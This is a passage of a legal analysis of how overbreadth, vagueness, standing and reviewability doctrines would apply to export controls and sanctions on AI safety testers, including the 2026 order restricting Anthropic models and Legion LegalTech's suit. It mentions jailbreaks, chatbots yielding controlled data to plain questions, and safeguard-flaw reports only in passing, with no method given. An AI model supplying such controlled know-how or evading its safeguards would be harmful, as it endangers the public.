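A researcher may also bring a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down an entire rule. The challenger normally has to show that no application of the rule would be valid. Under the overbreadth exception for speech, a court may strike down a rule that has many lawful applications if it also forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to them. Even someone whom the government could lawfully punish can bring this challenge. The exception addresses the chilling effect, in which people keep quiet out of fear and so never bring a case of their own.

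The modern overbreadth test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Broadrick et al. v. Oklahoma et al* (1973), in which state employees had allegedly asked co-workers to donate to their superior's political campaign. They argued that Oklahoma's limits on political activity by civil servants were so broad that nobody should have to obey them. The Court upheld the law and called overbreadth "strong medicine" to be used only as a last resort. Courts now interpret the challenged law, identify its lawful and unlawful applications, and compare the two.

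How a court interprets a rule can decide the case, as in the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Helaman Hansen took nearly $2 million from more than 450 foreigners by promising them US citizenship through "adult adoption", a route that does not exist. A jury convicted him under a law against encouraging or inducing people to enter or stay in the country illegally. The Ninth Circuit struck the law down because, in ordinary English, it could cover telling a tourist that she was unlikely to face consequences for overstaying her visa. The Supreme Court reversed 7–2. It read "encourage" and "induce" as criminal-law terms that cover only people who intend to bring about a specific unlawful act. It added that judges should choose a reading that avoids conflict with the Constitution if one is "fairly possible".

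In a facial overbreadth challenge, the challenger has to argue for the broadest reading of the rule, while the government argues for a narrow one. Researchers can therefore benefit even if the challenge fails. If the Justice Department persuaded a court that "services" did not include comments on a draft paper, researchers could rely on that reading afterwards.

*Moody* concerned Florida and Texas laws, passed in 2021, that limit how social-media companies remove or demote posts. The parties and the lower courts focused mainly on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. All nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed to send the cases back. The Court wanted to know whether the laws also covered Gmail's filters, Venmo's payments or Uber's rides, because it could not compare lawful and unlawful applications until someone had identified them. Justice Barrett wrote that a facial challenge to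 either law would probably force a court "to bite off more than it can chew".

The most useful case for the comparison itself is about trespass. Kevin Hicks entered a public housing development in Richmond, Virginia, after the housing authority had banned him. He did not claim that he had gone there to speak. Virginia's highest court nevertheless struck down the authority's trespass policy, because an unwritten part of it required people to get the manager's permission to hand out leaflets. Justice Antonin Scalia (2003), in *Virginia v. Kevin Lamont Hicks*, reversed that ruling for a unanimous Supreme Court. The policy applied to everyone, including drug dealers, roller skaters and bird watchers, who would far outnumber people with leaflets. Scalia wrote that overbreadth will "rarely, if ever" defeat a law that is not aimed at speech or at conduct closely tied to it, such as picketing. He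 added that the challenger must show the overbreadth from the rule's text "and from actual fact".

### Two rules put to the test

The table applies this procedure to the deemed-export rule and to a sanctions ban on services. There is no known court ruling on whether the deemed-export rule is overbroad.

| | Deemed-export rule | Ban on services to a listed party |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers on a narrow reading | Showing unpublished, controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States | Work done for the party, apart from supplying finished informational materials |
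| Applications that are probably lawful | A chip engineer shows a foreign colleague secret production drawings | A bank runs the party's accounts, or a company hosts its servers |
| Applications that may be unlawful | A tester explains a flaw to a foreign student before she has decided whether to publish | An American comments on the party's draft paper or gives it legal advice |
| Likely result | The rule survives | The ban survives, but a court may remove some speech from it |

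Challengers can fairly argue that the deemed-export rule, unlike the trespass policy in *Hicks*, is aimed at communication, because a conversation can count as an export even if nothing crosses a border. *Hicks* therefore does not settle the case.

The outcome of an overbreadth challenge may depend heavily on which "law" the court examines. Justice David Souter raised this question in a short separate opinion in *Hicks*, and the Supreme Court has not fully answered it. If the court considered the whole of the EAR, conversations between researchers would make up a small share of the applications compared with shipments of machinery and chips. If it considered only the deemed-export rule, nearly every application would involve sharing information.

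The government would probably still win. The exclusions for published information and fundamental research already remove most academic speech from the rule. Much of what remains is industrial know-how, and a court could uphold limits on sharing it even under a demanding test. The challengers would also need actual examples. In *Hansen*, nobody could name one prosecution for protected speech in 70 years, and the U.S. Supreme Court gave weight to that. No AI tester is publicly known to have faced charges under the deemed-export rule, and the surveys of security researchers contain little about export controls.

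The ban on providing services to anyone on the SDN List covers banking, shipping and repairs as well as advice. A challenge to the whole ban would almost certainly fail because the ban has many lawful applications, such as denying ships and bank accounts to an arms dealer.

The overbreadth comparison changes when the government puts people on a sanctions list whose American colleagues mainly talk to them and write for them. This helps explain why Judge Furman granted such broad relief in November 2026 from the sanctions on the International Criminal Court. Prosecutors and human rights groups want evidence, training and legal argument from Americans. Furman removed only speech-based services from the ban, a partial remedy that *Broadrick* allows.

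Sanctions on an AI laboratory would fall between these examples. Americans might comment on its papers, but they might also supply it with chips, cloud computing and engineering work, all of which the government could lawfully ban. A court would therefore have less reason to think that the sanctions mainly restricted speech, but it could still exempt the comments.

### Why researchers would do better to challenge one application

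In each of these cases, the Supreme Court either pointed to as-applied challenges as the usual remedy or left room for them. It ended its opinion in *Hansen* by saying that such challenges "can take it from here". Justice Clarence Thomas would abandon the overbreadth doctrine altogether, which he says has no basis in the text or history of the First Amendment.

An as-applied challenge lets a judge consider one file, one recipient and one purpose. The researcher can choose her strongest facts and doesn't need to know how the EAR affects aircraft makers. The government has to explain why this exchange is dangerous. Text that one person writes for another has a better claim to protection than model weights or bare access, so a dispute over a written report would be a better test case than one over a closed account.

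But a victory normally protects only the person who sued, so other teams would still have to judge whether their own files were similar enough to the ones in that case. The researcher might also have to show the court the dangerous material, and the project could be over before the judge ruled. Scalia acknowledged in *Hicks* that many people would rather stay silent than take on the burden and risk of a lawsuit, and the small non-profit in the invented example would probably do the same.

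The invented team could bring a strong case of this kind. Suppose BIS refused it a licence to send the Chinese developer a private report detailing why a safeguard fails. The head of the lab could argue that the report is her own writing and that she will publish all of it in 90 days. The refusal would then only briefly delay access by China's armed forces, but it would deny the developer time to prepare a fix before attackers learned of the flaw. The government could answer that she remains free to publish immediately, and that even a short lead may help a company it links to the Chinese military.

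The team's case would be much weaker if the report included a working exploit that they never meant to publish. The refusal would then have a lasting effect on what the developer could obtain, and a judge could uphold the refusal for the same reason Karn lost.

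## Vagueness and fair notice

A rule can survive an overbreadth challenge and still be too vague to enforce. Overbreadth concerns how much protected speech a rule forbids, while vagueness concerns whether people can tell what it forbids. A law that made it a crime to describe any jailbreak to anyone would be clear but overbroad. A law against "irresponsible" tests of one named model would affect few people, but they could not tell which tests to avoid.

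The two doctrines also differ in who can use them. A person whom the government could lawfully punish can still challenge a law as overbroad, but normally not as vague. If the law plainly covers what she did, she cannot argue that it is unclear as applied to others. The Supreme Court applied that rule even to speech in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*.

### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

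Vagueness doctrine comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court said that a vague law can trap people who had no reasonable chance to know what it prohibits, and that it lets police officers, prosecutors and juries decide case by case what counts as an offence. Courts therefore test a law for fair notice and for the risk of arbitrary enforcement. Richard Grayned had joined a protest outside an Illinois high school and broken an ordinance against noise that disturbs a school in session. The Court upheld the ordinance because it was clearly about disrupting lessons.

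*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012) is a rare victory for people who lacked notice. The broadcasting regulator had long tolerated isolated swear words and brief nudity, then applied a stricter policy to programmes that had already aired. The Supreme Court set its decisions aside. The First Circuit's *United States v. Zhen Zhou Wu* (2013) quotes a distinction from *Fox*. A rule is vague if nobody can tell which fact the government has to prove, but not merely because that fact is hard to prove. Many disputes about test results are only about whether a fact can be proved. For example, two biologists may disagree on whether a transcript contains know-how peculiar to a listed pathogen, while agreeing that this is the test under the EAR.

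How clear a law must be depends on what kind of law it is. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a village's licensing rule for shops selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court was lenient because the rule regulated businesses, which can be expected to read the law before they act. Courts are stricter with criminal laws, since a mistake can mean prison, and strictest with laws that may restrict speech, since cautious people will give up lawful speech to stay safe.

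Export rules fit all three descriptions because they regulate trade, carry up to 20 years in prison, and can apply to a conversation between two scientists. In a case about a safety test, the government would stress that the rules regulate trade, while the tester would stress that they were being applied to a conversation.

### The requirement of a wilful violation

When a defendant in a criminal export case argues that the rules are too vague, the government usually answers that the law punishes only wilful violations. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew her conduct was unlawful, so someone who honestly misreads the rules should be safe from conviction.

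John Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, could hardly claim that he had misread the export rules. He was a consultant on an Air Force project to control small military drones with plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to change the airflow over a wing. A Chinese doctoral student of his gained access to the project's weekly reports, and an Iranian student had access to its test equipment. The university's export officer told Roth that the data were controlled and warned him not to take any material from the current project abroad. In May 2006 he flew to China with a printed report and more files on a flash drive and a laptop, though nobody opened the files there. A jury convicted him of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 export offences, and he received a four-year prison sentence.

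Roth's appeal concerned wilfulness rather than vagueness. He argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew the data were on the Munitions List. The Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Roth* (2011) that they only had to prove he knew that exporting the data was unlawful. The judges did not think this would trap innocent people, because only educated people with unusual access to military technology can export it. Roth repeated his argument in a petition to the Supreme Court, as Export Law Blog recounts, but the Court declined to hear the case.

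The Sixth Circuit's reasoning is harder to apply to chatbots. The Law Reform Institute obtained probable ITAR data from four developers' models by asking plain questions, so anyone with an account may now have the access that the judges thought unusual. A tester could argue that her case is more like a criminal tax case. In those cases, the Supreme Court requires proof that the defendant knew about the specific legal duty, because ordinary people easily break complicated tax rules by mistake.

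The wilfulness requirement eventually helped Doli Pulungan, an Indonesian businessman who tried in 2007 to buy 100 Leupold riflescopes and ship them secretly to Indonesia through Saudi Arabia. The Munitions List covers riflescopes "manufactured to military specifications". A State Department official testified that this model qualified but would not say what the specifications were. Judge Barbara Crabb had rejected a vagueness challenge before the trial. According to *United States v. Polungan* (W.D. Wis. 2008), which spells his name differently, she accepted that any lack of clarity would hurt the prosecution, which had to prove that he knew the export was illegal. The jury convicted him, and Crabb sentenced him to 48 months.

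The Seventh Circuit reversed the conviction in *United States v. Pulungan* (2009). Pulungan had lied to his associates because he believed an American arms embargo on Indonesia was still in force, though it had ended two years earlier. His lies therefore showed that he meant to break the embargo, but not that he knew the scopes needed a licence. The State Department had told the manufacturer in 2003 that they needed one, but nobody had told Pulungan or the public.

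Pulungan might have lost under the Sixth Circuit's approach, because he believed the export was unlawful. In his case, the government had conceded that it must also prove he knew about the licence requirement. The protection that the wilfulness rule gives a confused researcher may therefore depend on which appeals court covers her university.

Even at its strongest, the rule gives her only a defence at trial. Pulungan won about a year after his conviction, and a small non-profit could run out of money long before that. The rule also doesn't protect against civil penalties, which require no bad intent. A vagueness claim is weaker against those penalties too, because courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones.

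### Readers who are expected to understand the lists

The government also argues that export rules are written for specialists. Walter Lachman's companies sold industrial presses that squeeze material equally from every side, which can make carbon dense enough for ballistic missile parts. In 1985 they agreed to supply one to an Indian defence laboratory. The Commerce Department's control list covered presses with a chamber at least five inches wide and any control equipment "specially designed" for them.

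The companies could not get a British licence for the original 18-inch press, so they switched to a 4.9-inch one. They shipped it from the United States with a control panel for five heating zones, although the small press had only two. Their engineers later connected that panel to a larger press made in Europe.

A jury convicted Lachman, a colleague and two companies in 1995. Eight years later the trial judge acquitted them, ruling that the term "specially designed" was too vague. Officials had interpreted it in conflicting ways, and the minutes of a 1975 meeting of allied governments supported the defendants' view that the term covered only equipment with no other use.

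In *United States v. Lachman* (2004), the First Circuit reinstated the convictions. Dictionaries supported both readings, but the narrower one would have let exporters avoid the rule by adding a harmless second use. The judges expected sophisticated companies to work out the rule's meaning with their lawyers. They gave no weight to officials' private opinions or to remarks at industry seminars, partly because people planning to break the law could otherwise collect favorable remarks beforehand.

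The court did leave room for a fair-notice defence if an agency has given the public contradictory interpretations of a rule, or if the text is so unclear that only the agency can explain it and the agency has never published an explanation. Both exceptions could matter more to AI testers than they did to Lachman. The disputed phrase could also matter more to them. BIS did not define it until 2013, and it is now part of the agency's definition of intrusion software.

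The goods in *Wu* were phase shifters, small microchips with military and possibly commercial uses. Zhen Zhou Wu and Yufeng Wei ran a company that bought tens of millions of dollars' worth of American electronic parts a year, mainly for customers in China. The First Circuit accepted that an ordinary person might see nothing military about a phase shifter. But neither defendant could claim a lack of notice, because Wu had presented himself as an expert on export compliance and suppliers had warned the company in their paperwork that the chips were on the Munitions List.

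The judges still threw out the convictions for exporting those chips. When the company shipped them in June 2006, the government had not agreed on how to classify them. The Commerce Department had classified them as civil-military items in 2002, but a Defense Department committee had privately told the manufacturer in 2003 that they belonged under the ITAR. The State Department ruled on one of the two models 18 months after the shipment, and the trial judge told the jury to accept the department's view of both. The First Circuit held that the jury must decide whether an item was on the list at the time of the export. It upheld 15 of Wu's 17 convictions and 11 of Wei's 13.

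A tester on trial for sharing a transcript could rely on that ruling. BIS could send an expert to explain why the transcript contained controlled technology, but it could not settle the question by classifying the transcript after she had shared it.

The argument about expert readers is weaker against a doctoral student than against Wu. The government could reply that her university has an export office, and that the one at Roth's university gave him the correct answer. That reply is reasonable for a large university, but an independent tester may have no such office, and expertise in machine learning does not help with reading a list of pathogens.

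### The option of asking first

Exporters who are unsure can ask the State Department whether an item is on the Munitions List, or ask BIS how it would classify one. Not asking can count against a defendant. In *United States v. Lachman* (2008), the last appeal in the case, the First Circuit accepted that the jury could infer Lachman had not asked the Commerce Department because he expected it to refuse. He received three years' probation, with the first year in home detention, and a $250,000 fine.

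But the answers don't always reach the people who need them. The State Department does not officially publish its rulings on particular items, so a manufacturer could know a riflescope's status while a buyer did not. Agencies can also disagree, as they did over Wu's chips. BIS aims to issue advisory opinions within 30 days, which is too slow for a short testing window.

Silvergate and Shah (2010) argue in *The Degradation of the "Void for Vagueness" Doctrine* that courts have let the doctrine become so weak that judges punish people with no evil intent. The four export cases give this only limited support. Roth ignored explicit warnings, Lachman and Wu worked to get around rules they knew about, and Pulungan won. But prosecutors tend to choose defendants who hid something. A researcher who makes an honest mistake is more likely to settle a civil case, which leaves no court opinion, so these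 precedents are weak evidence of how a judge would treat her.

### "May assist or benefit"

The ban on supporting weapons work covers any service that a US person knows "may assist or benefit" chemical or biological weapons programmes. Those words are clear enough for an engineer who repairs equipment at a nerve-agent factory, but much less clear for a tester who publishes a general account of how a model's biological safeguards fail. Somebody could use almost any such account, and BIS's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so the tester would have to judge how likely it was that her work might help such a programme.

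The government could answer that the ban is broad rather than vague, because prosecutors know they must prove that the defendant knew her work could help a weapons programme. It could also cite *Holder*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to words such as "training" and "service". A challenge to the whole ban would therefore probably fail, particularly since the ban's purpose is obvious.

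A good-faith tester would do better to challenge the rule as applied to her. A judge could hold that reporting a flaw for repair is not "support" without striking anything down, much as the First Circuit used the export statute's purpose to interpret "specially designed". If the judge found that the text did not settle the question, the tester could point out that BIS has never published an answer for AI evaluations. That would bring her close to the second exception in *Lachman*.

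### "Services" to a sanctioned person

Sanctions orders forbid providing "services" to listed people, often without defining the word. Running a listed person's bank account is plainly a service, but commenting on their draft paper, checking their code or answering their question after a lecture may or may not be.

The fair-notice claim is stronger here because the government has taken inconsistent positions. OFAC first said that giving blocked speakers a platform in Beirut was a service, then withdrew that view. In *Rona v. Trump*, government lawyers conceded that the ICC order might forbid a legal brief, despite OFAC's online assurances about protected speech. The First Circuit noted that earlier fair-notice cases had relied on formal letters to regulated parties, so OFAC's letter to the conference organisers is better evidence than the seminar remarks in Lachman's case.

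The government can fairly say that its latest position on conferences is more lenient than its earlier one, and that it has not punished anyone under the earlier reading. It can also say that researchers may ask OFAC for guidance, but this is less persuasive because two advocacy groups say OFAC did not answer their questions.

Because the ban can restrict speech, a court should apply the strict version of the vagueness test. Even then, it would be unlikely to strike out the word "services", which clearly covers many activities. In the ICC cases, Judges Torresen and Furman instead protected speech-based services under the First Amendment. A First Amendment ruling helps a researcher more than a vagueness ruling would, because the government could cure vagueness by explicitly banning comments on draft papers.

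### A letter that outsiders cannot read

An is-informed letter can be clear to the company that receives it. Anthropic knew from Lutnick's June 2026 letter which models and users concerned the government, whether or not remote use was an export.

The public had no notice of the order until Anthropic announced it. Just Security noted soon afterwards that the government had not published the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. Harvard Law Review calls it a "secret letter issued without warning" and says Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, four days after Lutnick signed it.

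Suppose the developer of the closed model that the invented team uses receives such a letter and says nothing publicly. It blocks the accounts it can identify as foreign, but the lab head's account still works, and she lets the Canadian researcher type prompts into it. BIS might later accuse her of helping to cause an unlicensed release. A letter addressed to the developer probably would not bind her. If it did, a criminal charge would fail because she didn't know about the letter, and she would have a strong fair-notice defence against a civil penalty.

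*Pulungan* is the closest precedent because there, too, an agency had told a company something the defendant never learned. Chief Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the State Department's approach would allow "secret law", and he compared officials' keeping a designation in a drawer until a criminal trial to the tactics of totalitarian regimes. His remarks carry less legal weight than the result because the court reversed the conviction for lack of proof that Pulungan knew the rule. They also concern people who face punishment under a rule they could not read.

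Most researchers affected by the June letter faced no such risk. They lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic switched it off, so they could not break a rule about using it. Vagueness doctrine gives them little help because it protects people from punishment without notice, not from losing a supplier. They object that the government made a decision affecting them without giving reasons or letting them respond, and a more precisely worded letter would not have resolved that procedural complaint.

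The risk of arbitrary enforcement is a better basis for criticism. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that the company-specific actions created uncertainty for the AI and cloud-computing industries. Other developers could not tell from the leaked letter which abilities, or what kind of jailbreak, would lead to them receiving a similar one. Lutnick's second letter created the same difficulty for research institutions. According to Axios, it said that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" but did not explain what they were. A university outside the letter's annex of approved institutions had no published criteria for gaining approval.

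In *Pulungan*, Easterbrook suggested that the State Department could list in the published regulation each riflescope it had found to be covered, while making clear that the list was incomplete. BIS could do the same with AI models. It could also publish its letters with sensitive details removed, so that researchers would at least know which models needed a licence.

### Singling out one company

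An essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the June order violated several principles of the rule of law, including generality, which requires the government to treat like cases alike. Other developers also offer models with advanced hacking abilities, and the essay argues that if those abilities justified the order, the administration should have sent those developers letters too. The four House members who questioned Lutnick made a related point, writing that an action against a single model raised "important questions for the broader U.S. AI ecosystem" (Office of Rep. Liccardo).

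Anthropic's comparison with competing models supports the criticism for Fable 5. The criticism is weaker for Mythos 5, because an official could reasonably start with the model that Anthropic calls the best at hacking.

The essay also objects that the order lacked prospectivity, the principle that people should be able to adjust their behaviour to a rule before it applies to them. This objection is less convincing because the order, though a surprise, was not retroactive. Lutnick restricted future access and did not penalise Anthropic for having released the models three days earlier, whereas the regulator in *Fox* had condemned past broadcasts.

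The government's best reply is that a letter is faster and narrower than a rule. Kessler told Congress that a letter needs no interagency review, and officials who fear an imminent cyberattack can't wait months for a regulation. A rule covering every model with similar abilities would also have disrupted the customers of several companies instead of one. Such letters usually concern chip exports to China, where a public rule might also alert the buyer, who could then find another supplier.

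The need for speed was a good reason to issue the first letter, but a poor reason to leave the standard unpublished once the emergency had passed. The June letter bound few companies, but it covered every foreign person in the world, so its effect was broader than that of many published rules.

Anthropic would have had difficulty winning in court on this point alone. A company that claims the government singled it out must usually show that there was no rational basis for treating it differently, and the reported jailbreak gave officials at least an arguable basis. Anthropic's case would have been stronger with evidence that officials had known of an equally serious flaw in a competitor's model and done nothing.

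## Who can sue, and what a court may review

One of Anthropic's customers sued over the June 2026 order on the company's models, but no court decided whether the order was lawful. Federal courts hear only live disputes in which the defendant has injured the plaintiff or is about to, and Congress has limited what they may review. Many challenges to export and sanctions rules therefore end before a judge considers any constitutional claim.

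### Fear and credible threats

Standing is the right to bring a case. To have it, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would remedy it. A researcher fined by BIS clearly has standing, but one who drops a test for fear of a fine may not.

In the late 1960s the US Army collected information on civilians' political activities. Arlo Tatum and others sued, saying the surveillance discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4 in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). The Court said that the Army had not ordered or forbidden them to do anything, and that a "subjective" chill was not enough without actual harm or a specific threat of it.

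In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the plaintiffs were lawyers, journalists and human rights workers whose foreign contacts were likely targets of wiretaps. Some had begun travelling abroad to talk in person. The plaintiffs lost 5–4 because their fear rested on a chain of guesses about whom the government would target and by what means. The Court added that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never happen.

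The plaintiff in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), an anti-abortion group, faced a more definite threat. Ohio made some false statements in election campaigns a crime. The group planned a billboard accusing a congressman of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. He complained to the state elections commission, and a panel found probable cause that the group had broken the law. He withdrew the complaint after losing his seat, but the Supreme Court unanimously found that the group had standing because it intended to make similar statements, the law arguably forbade them, and the threat of enforcement was credible.

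A researcher who sues before she is punished would need similar facts. She should have a definite plan, such as sending a particular kind of file to a named colleague, and show that the rule arguably forbids it. A warning letter would be the best proof of a credible threat, but past prosecutions also help. In *Holder*, the Supreme Court let the plaintiffs sue in advance partly because the government had charged about 150 people under the same statute and had not ruled out prosecuting them.

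A credible threat of prosecution is hard to prove because no AI tester is publicly known to have been charged under the deemed-export rule. The small non-profit in the earlier example dropped its test over a 2% chance of an inquiry, and a judge could find that risk too speculative to support a lawsuit.

Government lawyers can also contest standing by reading their own rule narrowly. In the *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed in the Maine case on the ICC sanctions, they argued that the plaintiffs had not shown that the order restricted their activities, and had not first sought authorisation from OFAC. A researcher who loses on the first ground could at least cite the government's narrow reading later, as after a failed overbreadth challenge.

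The second objection is weaker because having to ask permission to speak is arguably an injury in itself. Judge Leon rejected a similar argument in the case over the sanctions on Francesca Albanese, according to *Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), filed in the Maine case. But the appeals court has suspended his ruling.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research met the standing requirement in July 2026, in its challenge to the visa policy on alleged censorship. Radsch (2026) reports in *Dispatch from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* that Judge James Boasberg named standing as one of four main issues at the May hearing. On 14 July he suspended the policy while the case continues, holding that it probably discriminates by viewpoint. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* lists a November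 order confirming that the suspension covers a disputed paragraph.

*Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers* (Tagliasacchi and Snyder, 2026) explains how the Coalition showed an injury. Both authors had worked at the Knight Institute, which represents the Coalition. Boasberg found that the Coalition itself had been concretely injured because some foreign researchers had halted or narrowed their work and others had become reluctant to speak publicly. The threat was also more specific than in *Laird*, because the government had already acted against leaders of two member organisations and Rubio had said he was ready to add more names.

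The hypothetical team would struggle to sue over the exploit files in its shared folder. License Exception ACE probably already lets the Chinese student read them in the lab, so the government would argue that no rule stops her. The team would have a better case over its private flaw report to the Chinese developer. If the head of the lab applied for a licence to send the finished report and BIS refused, she could point to a decision addressed to her that kept her from sending it.

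### What ECRA removes from review

A plaintiff with standing still needs a claim that the court may hear. People usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which requires agencies to invite comments on most new rules and lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. ECRA exempts export control decisions from nearly all of these provisions, except in certain penalty proceedings (50 U.S.C. 4821). So if BIS refuses a researcher a licence, she can't ask a judge to overturn the refusal just because it was unreasonable or unexplained.

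Licensing decisions under an earlier export statute were also "final and unreviewable", according to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure. When that statute lapsed, the government continued the controls under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). In 2010, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, noted that IEEPA does not mention judicial review and concluded that the Administrative Procedure Act allowed it. Exporters lost that route when Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018.

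They can still argue that the agency exceeded its powers under the statute, which lawyers call an ultra vires claim. *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022) shows how hard such a claim is to win. In 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List for using forced labour, which the company denies. Changji argued that the part of ECRA on listing foreign threats covers dangers such as terrorism and weapons proliferation but not human rights. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim because another clause allows any other action that is necessary to carry out the statute and that the law does not prohibit.

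Under this test, a challenger must show that the agency plainly broke a "clear and mandatory" command in the statute. An ordinary misreading is not enough. Katsas quoted an earlier judge who called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football.

He also doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could support an ultra vires claim. In a case about the June order, a court might therefore have refused to consider the critics' point about the limited set of countries in section 744.22, which is a regulation. The complaint about skipped procedures is more suitable for review because it rests on a statute, section 4817 of ECRA, provided the statute clearly requires those procedures.

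Constitutional claims probably survive too, because section 4821 mentions only the APA. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), which concerned a CIA employee's dismissal, the Supreme Court held that judges should not read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress clearly says so. Changji also made a constitutional claim, but did not rely on it when it sought the early injunction that the D.C. Circuit considered. An American tester who only wants BIS to look at her transcript again may therefore have to turn a complaint about poor reasoning into a First Amendment case.

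The government has good reasons to want limited review. Export decisions often depend on intelligence and diplomacy, and if a judge suspended a control by mistake, the goods could leave the country before an appeal. Moloney (2025) proposes leaving BIS's powers intact but having the committee that decides on Entity List entries give listed parties a factual justification and cite the ECRA provisions behind it.

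Review under the ITAR is also narrow. Congress has barred courts from reviewing decisions to place items on the Munitions List. A former official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) said the State Department office that administers the ITAR has long considered its rules exempt from APA review.

Sanctions are easier to challenge because IEEPA has no equivalent of section 4821. A blocked person can argue under the APA that OFAC acted arbitrarily, which is the only claim Judge Furman left open to the three ICC judges. The visa policy was also open to APA review, according to the legal blog internetcases. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* describes an August 2026 ruling in which the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic was open to APA review too, at least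 in the district court.

The hypothetical team would have more arguments against OFAC than against BIS. If BIS refused to let it send the flaw report, the head of the lab could raise only constitutional or ultra vires claims. If the developer were on the SDN List and OFAC refused, she could also argue that the refusal was arbitrary, although an SDN listing would limit what she could lawfully do more than a BIS listing would.

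### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It was building Fable 5 into its products when the June order took the model offline. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the order covered them directly.

Legion sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June 2026, eleven days after Lutnick's letter. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company named Lutnick among the defendants and asked the judge to cancel the order. Business Standard quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", because a company that falls behind in a fast-moving field cannot make up the lost time.

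The order was addressed to Anthropic, which had switched the models off itself, so Legion had to connect its loss to the government. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* (2026) reports that Legion claimed contractual access to Fable 5 and said Anthropic had acted only "under threat of enforcement consequences". That approach was sound, since the Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that a plaintiff may sue over harm caused by someone whom the government has effectively coerced. The claim was strongest for the Canadian developers, because the government could have argued that Legion's American staff lost access only through Anthropic's inability to check nationality.

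Legion alleged that the order exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the APA, and sought a preliminary injunction, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Section 4821 was an obvious obstacle to the APA claim, and the ECRA claim would have had to meet the test in *Changji*. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were exempt as informational materials, as Harvard Law Review notes. That exemption is part of IEEPA, which Lutnick had not cited, so Legion would first have had to explain why the exemption applied.

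No judge ruled on any of this. Lutnick eased the order three days after Legion sued and withdrew it four days later. Sawicki (2026) reports that Legion had dropped its claims by 7 July.

Anthropic had the clearest standing, but it said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. A developer that needs officials' goodwill for its next release has good reason to negotiate, even if its customers would benefit more from a ruling. Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, said he sued because the government might do the same to another company, such as OpenAI, but the case left no precedent to prevent that.

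### When a dispute ends too soon

If Legion had continued, the government would probably have asked the judge to dismiss the case as moot, meaning that a court order could no longer change anything. A claim for money could have kept the case from being moot, but the federal government is immune from most such claims.

Courts make an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The challenged action must be too short for a court to review before it ends, and the same plaintiff must reasonably expect to face it again. An order that lasted eighteen days easily meets the first condition, since the Supreme Court has treated two years as too short.

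The second condition is harder to meet. Legion could have cited Kessler's testimony about the tools BIS still has. The government could have answered that the June order concerned one reported flaw, which Anthropic had since addressed. Rothrock's worry about OpenAI would have helped only if Legion itself was likely to lose access to a model.

Another exception applies when a defendant voluntarily stops what it was doing. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and said it would not put him back based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because that statement did not rule out listing him again for the same kind of conduct. Law360's *Judge Questions Whether 'Lawfare' Fund Fight Is Really Moot* reports that in September 2026 a judge in Virginia seemed unlikely to dismiss a challenge to a cancelled government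 fund, because she feared that officials could revive it in another form. Legion could have made the same argument, though Lutnick might have shown that he lifted the order because the safeguards had improved.

The hypothetical team could make its case moot by publishing. If BIS refused a licence for the private flaw report, the head of the lab would have about 90 days to get a ruling before her paper came out. Publication would free the report from the EAR, leaving no refusal for a judge to overturn. The repetition exception suits her better than Legion, because a lab that regularly tests this developer's models can expect to find another flaw and face another refusal.

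### Evidence the challenger cannot see

BIS might refuse the licence because of classified intelligence about the developer's work for the Chinese military. The judge can read such material alone, without showing it to the head of the lab or her lawyer. IEEPA expressly allows this when a court reviews a sanctions decision based on classified information.

Courts do require the government to disclose some of its evidence. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it on national-security grounds to sell them. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence. In another case, the Ninth Circuit said OFAC should have considered giving a blocked charity an unclassified summary of the classified evidence or letting a lawyer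 with security clearance see it. But the court upheld the charity's designation because the error had made no difference.

Both had lost control of property, which gave them a claim to a fair procedure. If BIS refuses a researcher a licence, she may not have such a claim. She could still argue that BIS is restricting her speech and should have to justify the restriction in court.

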